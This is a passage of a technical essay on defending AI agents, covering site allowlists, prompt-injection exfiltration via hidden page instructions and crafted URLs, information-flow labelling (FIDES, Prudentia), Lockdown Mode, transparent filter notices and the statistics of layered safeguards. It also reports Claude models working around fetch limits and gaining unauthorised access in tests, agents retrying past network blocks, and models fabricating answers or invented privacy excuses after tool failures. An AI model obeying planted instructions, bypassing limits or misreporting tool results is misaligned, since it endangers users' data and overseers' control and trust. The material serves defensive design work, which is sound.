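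### Lists of permitted and forbidden sites

Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because it denies access to any site that isn't listed. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts either kind of list, but not both in the same request. An entry automatically covers a site's subdomains, so a developer who allows a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain allows every customer's pages. An entry can also be limited to one section of a site, such as its blog.

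These controls vary between providers. According to Posit's *tool_web_fetch*, the documentation for a programming library that works with both Claude and Google's Gemini, site lists take effect only with Claude. A developer who switched an agent from Claude to Gemini would have to enforce the list somewhere else.

Redirects are another weakness. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately redirect to another. A check on the first address alone would miss this, so the tool layer has to check each address in the chain before requesting it. Anthropic also warns about domain names that contain a letter from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. Someone reviewing an allowlist by eye could approve a lookalike site.

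A harder problem is that a reputable site can carry text from anyone. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated versions of the forum site Reddit and of GitLab, where programmers share code. The attackers put their instructions in ordinary posts and bug reports. Against four older OpenAI models with no special defence, 14.6% to 61.1% of the attacks diverted the agent from its task, depending on the model and the site. An allowlist that included Reddit and GitLab would not have stopped any of these attacks.

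A very short allowlist avoids some of this, but it excludes useful pages, as a small curated corpus does. OpenAI adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking.

### Why limits on tools suit prompt injection

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to read the attacker's text while the agent has access to private data and a way to send it out. The hidden instruction on the hotel page to forward booking emails works only if the agent can open the mailbox and send a message to an outside address. Training and guard models are meant to stop the model from following the instruction, but the tool layer can block the outgoing message even if the model does follow it.

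Limiting what the tools can reach is useful because detecting injections is unreliable and can stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent frontier model, with and without a detector called PIGuard. The detector cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from less than 10% to zero. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, with no attack present, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks.

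In the same benchmark, attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. A request like "Pay Anna £40" gives an attacker less room to change what the agent does than "deal with whatever is in this letter". Each group had few cases, but the other sets of tasks mostly showed the same pattern.

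### Rules about web addresses

The hotel could also steal data without an email. It could put an instruction on its page for the agent to load a picture from an address that ends with the user's booking reference. The hotel could then read the reference in its server logs, and the user probably wouldn't notice.

Anthropic guards against this by limiting Claude to addresses already in the conversation. The rule also excludes addresses that come from Anthropic's own code execution tools, because Claude could use those tools to build new ones. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, judged that stopping Claude from making up addresses gives the most protection against common attacks. But he noted that the system also accepts addresses in results from the developer's own tools, and those addresses may already have private content attached.

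The fetch tool also limits the possible damage by rejecting addresses longer than 250 characters. Developers can cap the number of fetches too, although there is no cap by default. With a cap of ten, an attacker could extract at most 2,500 characters through the addresses, which is too few to copy a whole mailbox but enough to steal a password. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

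OpenAI uses a different test. Its agents automatically load an address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, has already recorded that exact address. A news article passes, but an address ending in somebody's booking reference almost certainly doesn't, even on a famous site. If an address fails, the agent must try another site or ask the user to approve the link.

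This limit also affects legitimate addresses that the crawler has never recorded. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search link that reveals to the search company that the user lives in London. The user may be happy to share this, but the software can't verify that. ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

A search query can also carry private text to another company. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a system that checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It covers both searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research tasks. When Safe Url detects a transfer, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks for approval.

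These address rules don't make a page trustworthy. A page at a public address can still contain dangerous advice about honey or a hidden instruction, and OpenAI says its check doesn't cover misleading content.

### Stored copies and Lockdown Mode

The agent can also read a stored copy of a page. Its request then goes to the company that holds the copy, so the site's owner receives nothing. Some fetch tools, including Anthropic's, keep copies only to save time. These tools don't give the same protection, because they can still contact the live site when they have no copy.

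OpenAI uses stored copies as a security measure in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. Browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In February 2026, Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reported a first release for business and institutional plans. OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

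The setting still existed in October 2026. According to its help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it disables Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT also can't download files or fetch images from the web, and its search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to stop the last stage of a data theft, when the data leaves. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will, because apps that remain switched on may still let data out. The mode also doesn't keep hidden instructions away from the model, since a stored page or an uploaded file can contain one, and that instruction may still make an answer wrong.

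Lockdown Mode also falls short of complete mediation because it has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone who turned it on to protect a confidential document and then gave the same document to Codex would need to limit Codex's network access separately.

### Read-only access and limits on sending

A developer can let the agent read on its own but require approval before it changes anything. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in the programming tool Visual Studio Code, which runs read-only tool calls by itself and asks the user to approve the rest. An agent with only read access to a mailbox could summarise the booking emails but couldn't forward them.

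"Read-only" needs a careful definition, however, because even fetching a web page sends an address to an outside server. In its advice to administrators of Lockdown Mode, OpenAI therefore considers who can observe the effects of each action. It rates reading from a trusted app as lower risk because reading creates nothing an attacker could see, though it may supply the data he wants to steal. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it when the administrator can't confirm that the result stays hidden from attackers. For instance, an agent could leak a password by putting it in the title of a meeting on a shared calendar.

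The tool layer can also scan text before it leaves. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes Sensitive Data Protection, a service that recognises types of private information and can remove or mask them in a model's input or output. Google Cloud says this adds delay and can block too much. The service recognises only the kinds of data that somebody has defined, so it might catch a card number but miss a sentence about a planned merger.

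A person who has approved 40 harmless actions in a morning may not read the 41st approval prompt. Kolluri and colleagues call this *confirmation fatigue*, and it is one reason to have software decide as many cases as it safely can.

### Labelling data by its source

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a scheme built by Microsoft researchers that settles many of these cases by recording where data came from. Every piece of data carries one label marking it as trusted or untrusted and another listing the people who may read it.

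When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything that draws on an untrusted source becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the readers

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. The user's request is trusted, but the emails are not, because anybody can send one.

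With labels and checks alone, everything the model does after reading the emails counts as untrusted. The software then blocks the stolen message, which stops the attack, but it may also block the genuine summary, in which case the user's task fails too.

FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails away from the model that makes the decisions:

1. The main model calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text under a name such as "emails_0" and gives the model only the name.
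2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails_0". The software stores the summary as "summary_0" without showing it to the main model.
3. The main model calls the sending tool, with the manager as recipient and "summary_0" as the message.
4. The software checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the user's request, so the call passes. Only then does the software insert the text of the summary.

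The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which can't send anything. It might still make that model write an empty or misleading summary, so the scheme protects the agent's actions better than the accuracy of its answers.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the untrusted text. For example, a user might want the agent to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no. An attacker might cause the wrong reply but can't use it to send the main model a new instruction, because the reply carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues didn't include this feature in their experiments because few of the test tasks needed it.

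CaMeL, a similar scheme from another group, is stricter. As Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the agent's plan can't depend on anything the tools return during the task.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present, and the number of successful injections in a separate test with attacks.

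| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES reduced average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 50%. PIGuard caused a drop of about the same size, though the models and tasks differed. Adaptive attacks still got past PIGuard, whereas a label check applies the same rule however an attack is worded.

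But the zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but a developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. If the developer labels a company wiki as trusted and an attacker can edit it, the check will let the attacker's instructions through.

Some tasks were lost because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or read untrusted data that it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes.

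Better models won't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. The scheme forbids following instructions from an untrusted file, and its labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged.

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Costa's, argue that this comparison overstates the scheme's drawbacks, because an agent without such checks often asks a person to approve every action with consequences. They therefore counted the tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, finished 59.1%.

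Prudentia gives the main model its rules, so the model can plan actions that won't break them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of answering ten separate questions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Vouching for a whole email is risky because one careless click makes everything in it trusted. The experiments assumed that people would always recognise and stop an attack.

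On the simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval. Those tasks were unusually favourable because the user wanted only to post a comment or vote for a post, which the agent could do without reading anyone else's text. A research agent has to read untrusted pages, and what it reads determines where it looks next.

Labels also can't stop every leak of private information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's choice of which pages to open can reveal what its user asked, and that FIDES barely reduced this leak.

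### When the agent works around a limit

Defences against prompt injection are based on the assumption that unwanted behaviour starts with an outsider's text. But an agent may also work around a restriction while carrying out its user's own request. The trust label doesn't help in that case, because the request is trusted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases in which Claude reached data behind a restriction, worked around limits in its own fetch tool, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

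The company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*; Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This is reasonable for tests, which can often run on stored pages, but a company that sells a search agent can't do the same without removing much of what its customers pay for.

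A fetch rule may work well against a hotel's hidden instruction, which gets only a few chances, but less well against a capable agent that keeps trying other ways to finish its task. Developers should therefore test the rule both with hostile pages and with an agent that has a strong reason to get past it.

An instruction to the model is an even weaker limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet, so the limit existed only in their instructions.

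Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further check on these tests, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like any classifier, it can miss things, so it can't replace closing the network connection.

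Developers can check the connection without relying on a model. They can put a harmless page at an address the rules forbid, then try to open it from the search tool, the browser, the command line and every connected app. If any of them returns the page, the agent has a route the checks don't cover.

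## Showing what was withheld and correcting mistakes

A user can see when an agent refuses, but usually can't see when a filter has removed a page from the agent's search results. The agent usually receives the next page on the list instead, and the user gets an ordinary-looking answer. If the filter removed the page by mistake, the user doesn't know to complain, so the developer doesn't learn of the mistake either.

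Suppose a nurse asks her hospital's agent how long after a paracetamol overdose the antidote still works. The best result is a poison centre's page, but the filter classifies it as information about suicide methods and removes it. The agent might tell her that no guidance exists, answer from its training, or try to get the information another way. Researchers have observed all three, although mostly in tests of faults and gaps rather than safety filters.

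### What agents do when information is missing

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and deleted the articles containing the answers from the agents' index. In one setup, the search tool still returned its best remaining matches, as it would if a filter had silently removed a page. In another, the tool reported that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows percentages of questions, averaged over two question sets.

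| Agent | Said it didn't know: other pages returned | Said it didn't know: failure reported | Wrong or hedged: other pages returned | Wrong or hedged: failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

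When the tool returned other pages, 65% of the wrong answers copied something from an irrelevant passage. Telling the models about the failure largely solved this problem for the Qwen models and helped Haiku. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, kept answering, and in 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the report and answered from memory. This can be useful, since they were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions, but the nurse needs to know whether an answer comes from current guidance or from a model's training. A standing instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence worked better on them than the tool's report, though they still followed it on only 17% of the questions. The scoring counted some correct answers as wrong, which overstates the error rates but doesn't affect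 the comparisons.

A missing page can also make an agent do worse than if it had never searched. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document supporting the right answers from an index and gave six agents four attempts at each question. On average they found the answer to 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The index still contained misleading documents chosen for their difficulty, so an ordinary filter would probably do less damage.

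If the tool returns nothing, the agent may report that nothing exists. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents using commercial databases that returned empty results because the agents' search terms didn't match the databases' own. In 94 such cases, agents wrongly told the user there were no matching records 41% of the time and invented a figure 12% of the time. They tried a different term in 11 cases and never recovered the missing records. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, but the results are unfavorable to its suppliers. A filter that returns an empty list would give the agent the same misleading signal.

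Agents also try other routes. After the tool reported a failure, Sonnet 5.5 increased its searches on one question set from 2.2 to 4.3 per question. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that ran into a network block made an average of 10.5 blocked attempts per trial. Persistence would help the nurse if it led to another hospital's guidance, but it could also help an agent bypass a filter that was working correctly.

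### Telling the agent about a block

The format of a tool's response has a large effect on the model's honesty. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning the model asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. A filter that blanks out text and reports a successful fetch is therefore a particularly bad design.

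A short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Other software can also read this line and flag the answer. The main tests used one fairly old model, but three others showed a similar pattern.

A model may also invent a policy to explain a technical fault. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found this in one of 396 responses when tools silently failed, and in 15 of 380 when the models were also told to protect privacy and data security. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. One model said privacy protocols prevented it from giving a patient's allergy history, when the tool had returned nothing usable. These were older models, and the rate was only about 4% even with the added instruction, but a nurse who got this answer would ask for permission instead of reporting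 a fault. The software should therefore write the notice about a block itself rather than rely on the model to explain it.

The wording of the notice also matters. Haiku 4.5 answered that it didn't know on 49% of Chandradevan and colleagues' unanswerable questions when it got an empty list, and on 57% when it got an explanation. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised the rate to 81%. Putting a low-confidence warning above the usual results barely changed the rate (29%, compared with 28% without it), so labelling doubtful pages but leaving them in the results is unlikely to be enough.

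Suggesting another query makes sense when the index lacks a page, but not when a filter has blocked it. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that removing suggestions of other ways to continue prevented more policy violations than labelling the block as a denial.

Telling an agent why a call was blocked can still help. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested different messages in 70 cases where a policy blocked an agent's tool call. The agent completed the user's task in 50% of cases when the message named the failed condition, compared with 32.5% when it stated only that the system had denied the call. Agents that got the explanation also had fewer repeated blocks.

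### Notices and complaints on the web

Search engines and web filters have several ways to show people what is missing. When Google removes a result after a copyright complaint, it generally puts a notice on the results page with a link to the complaint in the Lumen archive, where the searcher can find out who asked for the removal and why. An agent may never receive this notice, just as it may miss a helpline box.

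Web servers can send status code 451 when a legal demand stops them from providing a page. Bray (2016), in *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*, specifies that the response should explain who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and pages it covers. A link should identify whoever is blocking the page. Because the code differs from the 404 sent for a missing page, an agent needn't conclude that the page doesn't exist. But Bray warns that software can't rely on servers to send the code, because some authorities may also forbid disclosure of the demand.

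According to *Understanding HTTP 451* (2025), the network company Cloudflare sent the HTTP 451 code for about 200 domains linked to unauthorised streaming after a UK court order. But when *ICLab* (2019) measured censorship around the world, it found only 23 websites that returned the code, and some of them gave no explanation. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found that when European internet providers blocked sanctioned Russian media, users got no reason for the block in 74% of the cases it measured.

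A newer proposal covers filters in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. In *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS*, Wing, Reddy and colleagues (2026) define a message that can contain a reason code, a written justification, the name of the organisation responsible and a contact for reporting mistakes. They point out that people who don't know why a site is unavailable may switch to an unfiltered service and lose their protection against malicious sites. A related draft by Nottingham and Adrian, *DNS Filtering Transparency*, adds a reference number that people can look up in a public database such as Lumen.

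Large search companies also publish transparency reports with the number of removal requests they receive. These totals can show a sudden increase in removals, but the nurse can't use them to check whether her results are incomplete.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove or demote what a user has posted. Most online platforms must also let that user contest the decision free of charge for at least six months. Platforms can't leave these complaints entirely to software, and the user can also take the dispute to an independent body. However, these rights mainly help the person who posted the material, and they would not alert the nurse to the missing page. They also apply more clearly to social networks than to search engines.

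It is hard to say how many mistakes these remedies correct. In interviews for Urban and colleagues' study of copyright takedowns, online services reported receiving few counter-notices, the formal replies that contest a removal. Yet more than a quarter of the takedown requests in the study's main sample were questionable, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that a filter makes few mistakes.

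### Who controls the list

Critics of filtering argue that once a company has the software to remove one kind of page from an index, it can add another subject to its blocklist in seconds, and that searchers would find this hard to notice because their results would change only slightly.

Studies by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, give this argument considerable support. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) found more than 60,000 rules that partly or completely censored results on eight search services available in China. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had more rules than Microsoft's Bing, but the study found that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Bing also restricted results from more website domains on average.

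One country's censorship can also affect users in other countries. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) tested which people's names Bing left out of its search suggestions. The missing names mainly related to eroticism or to subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even for users in North America. Missing suggestions don't affect an agent, but a company that sells filtered search results to agent developers could similarly apply one country's rule in others.

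One reply is that people can audit a written blocklist more easily than what a model has been trained to refuse. An auditor can search the blocklist for the names of opposition politicians, compare this month's version with last month's, and ask who added each entry. Refusal training changes a model's parameters, which contain no readable list of forbidden subjects, so an auditor can test thousands of requests and still miss one that the model would refuse.

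This advantage disappears if nobody outside the company can read the list. Citizen Lab had to discover the rules by testing the services, as researchers do when they study a model's refusals. Companies that sell web filters usually keep their lists secret because the lists are much of what they sell. Publishing a list of child abuse sites would also help people find those sites. The operator of a guard model can keep a record of what it blocks, but the model has no written list to read.

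A developer who uses this argument to defend filtering should therefore let an independent auditor read the full list and its history of changes, even if the public can't. The developer can also publish the categories, the number of entries in each and the reason for every new category. That would make it harder to turn a self-harm filter into a political one without anyone noticing.

### A message for one blocked page

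In the nurse's case, the tool layer could add this record to the search results in place of the poison centre's page.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Withheld by filter |
| Results withheld | 1 |
| Category | Suicide and self-harm methods |
| Reason | Guard model's score exceeded the threshold |
| Decided by | Hospital search filter, version 41 |
| Reference | 7F3K |
| Appeal route | Hospital filter desk |

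The status differs from "no results" and "search failed". The agent's standing instructions should tell it not to claim that no guidance exists, and to say when it is answering from memory. The record leaves out the page's address because the agent might use another tool to open the page.

The filter should choose the category and reason from a fixed set of codes. Free text is useful to a person, but if the filter copied words from the blocked page into the explanation, it could pass on a hidden instruction. Wing and colleagues similarly prohibit software from basing security decisions on the written justification in their messages.

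The interface should show the nurse a notice that the model can't alter: "One search result was withheld as possible self-harm content. Reference 7F3K. Request a review." She then knows the answer may be incomplete and can phone the poison centre. A nurse who is treating a patient can't wait until Monday for a review, so the hospital might let clinical staff open the page immediately and have someone check the decision afterwards. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has a similar setting in which the agent tells the user what the system denied and asks for permission.

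The log should store the query, the address, a copy of the page, the guard model's score, the threshold, the filter version, any other routes the agent tried and its final answer. With this information, a reviewer can see that the page gives treatment advice to clinicians, restore it, and look for other poison centre pages that the filter blocked for the same reason. The reviewer can then add these pages to the set that every new filter version must let through. Because the log contains questions about patients, the hospital should restrict access to it and delete entries after a fixed period.

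### Checking blocks that nobody appeals

Appeals will reveal only a fraction of the mistakes, since many users will ignore the notice or assume the filter was right. The developer should therefore have people review a random sample of blocked pages. Suppose the filter blocks 20,000 pages in a month and users appeal 12 of the blocks. Reviewers check 400 blocked pages chosen at random and find that 60, or 15%, were harmless. The filter probably wrongly blocked about 3,000 pages that month (plausibly between roughly 2,300 and 3,700), while a report based only on appeals would have counted at most 12.

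If only 2% of the blocked pages concern overdoses, a random sample of 400 will include about eight of them. That is too few to show whether the filter is blocking pages that nurses need, so the developer should again draw extra pages from important subjects. The reviewers should also get some pages that the filter let through, and they shouldn't be told which pages were blocked, because that could influence their judgement.

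For each wrongful block, the developer can run the task again with the page restored and compare the two answers. Repeating both versions several times helps separate the effect of the missing page from the model's normal variation. If the nurse's agent found the same guidance elsewhere, the block did her little harm. If it gave an outdated time limit without the page, the block was a serious mistake even if it affected only one task.

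### What a notice gives away

A notice also gives information to people who want to misuse the agent. If the man who wants his former partner's messages learns that the filter withheld a page about "covert monitoring software", he can search for that phrase in an ordinary browser. Someone who writes hostile pages can have an agent fetch them, then keep changing the wording until the notice no longer appears.

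Hiding what was filtered gives only limited protection against misuse. A user trying to get around the filter can compare the agent's results with those of an ordinary search engine, and the author of a hostile page can see whether the agent reads it. A nurse who has no reason to check is less likely to notice that something was withheld. The developer can tell users what was withheld and still make misuse harder by naming only broad categories, hiding the guard model's score and limiting how often one account can test similar pages.

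The notice can also vary with the harm.

| Blocked material | What the user learns | Who can see the address |
|---|---|---|
| Health page blocked as self-harm content | Category, reference and appeal route | Reviewers, and clinical staff with permission |
| Page selling covert monitoring software | That a policy removed a result, and how to appeal | Reviewers |
| Hotel page with a hidden instruction | That the comparison leaves out this hotel for security reasons | The user and the security team |
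| Page on a child abuse blocklist | That the law prevents access | The organisation that maintains the list, and authorised staff |

To handle the EU's right to have pages delisted from searches for a person's name, Google shows a general notice on most name searches saying that it may have removed some results, whether or not it has removed any. This avoids revealing who asked for a removal, but searchers can't learn from it whether anything is missing. A similar notice on every answer from the hospital's agent would avoid revealing whether the filter had withheld anything, but the nurse would soon stop reading it.

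## Combining the layers and testing the whole

Every safeguard described so far lets some harm through, so developers put several in a row so that one can catch what another misses. Security engineers call this *defence in depth*. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people widely recommend layers but don't work out how much each one contributes. A layer's contribution depends largely on how often it misses the same cases as the others.

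### What a second layer adds

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that refusal training misses 20% of harmful requests, and that a filter misses 40% when the developer tests it alone. If their errors are independent, the filter also misses 40% of the requests that got past refusal, and the two together miss

0.20 × 0.40 = 8%.

Requests that get past refusal may also be harder than average for the filter. If refusal misses 20% of harmful requests and the filter misses 70% of those, the two layers together miss 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The filter would still miss only 40% when tested on its own, so a developer who tested the layers separately would expect them to miss 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% together.

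A filter on retrieved pages misses every answer that the model gives from memory. If the model uses memory to answer a quarter of the requests that get past refusal, and the filter misses 40% of the rest, the filter misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55% overall. If 20% of harmful requests get past refusal, then 0.20 × 0.55 = 11% of all harmful requests succeed.

In general, two layers with miss rates p and q together miss

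pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between their errors and is 0 if they are independent. With miss rates of 20% and 40%, a correlation of only 0.31 raises the combined rate from 8% to 14%.

Wrongful blocks also accumulate. If refusal training rejects 2% of harmless requests and the filter independently blocks 5%, the two together block 6.9% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). If the filter's mistakes include all the requests that refusal training wrongly rejects, the total is only 5%.

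Because harmful requests are rare, a second layer can block many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops, especially if both layers tend to miss the same harmful requests. Among 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, the filter in this example wrongly blocks about 485 harmless requests that refusal would have let through. It stops 12 more harmful requests if the two layers' errors are independent, but only six if it misses 70% of the harmful requests that refusal missed. The number of harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped then doubles from about 40 to about 81.

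### Why the same cases get past both layers

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting each other, to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Engineers hoped that a system running several separately written versions and following the majority would be very reliable, because different authors would make different mistakes.

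Each program passed more than 99% of a million tests, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

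*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Combining programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests in a million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

An agent's safeguards can share a weakness. If a man who wants his former partner's messages asks only how to recover an account, refusal, query screening and page screening all fail because none of the text they check is harmful. A fourth layer that checks the same text would probably fail too. A guard model and an agent trained on similar examples of harmful requests may also both fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind.

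Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give one-third. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using a guard model from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, and the overlap may grow as models improve.

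*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on wrong answers. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A safety system can block whenever any one layer flags a problem, so it can benefit from a single layer that is right even when a majority vote would overrule it. But it also makes every wrongful block that any layer makes.

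In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for different Gemini models (0.40). Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open models, which were less accurate, raised this to 3.8. If the errors of refusal and the filter in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.42, the two together would miss about 16% of harmful requests, instead of the 8% they would miss if their errors were independent.

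### Pairing a fixed rule with a model

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a live database, and used them to test a set of 174 fixed text patterns and several language models acting as judges.

| Combination | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
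| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second model still halved the misses, but independent errors would have cut them by nine-tenths. Yang converts results like these into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed together) ÷ ln(average miss rate),

where the average is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two models, n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and the model come to about 2.1. Pairs that included a judge from a third company came to between 1.3 and 1.4, so changing supplier made little difference.

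The rules' advantage has limits. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the model, too few to prove that the two make errors independently, and nobody was adapting the actions to get past them. Even if the errors are independent, the rules can still miss many actions. They missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases, mostly from cloud computing, which the rules did not cover.

An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed. A developer who looked only at the rules' own score would have seen an improvement, even though the whole system was no safer. The value of a new layer depends on how many failures it catches that the existing layers miss.

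### Results from deployed safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for layered safeguards in a commercial product. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against the model's own training alone, and 4.4% succeeded after the first version of the classifiers was added. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of what refusal had missed. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

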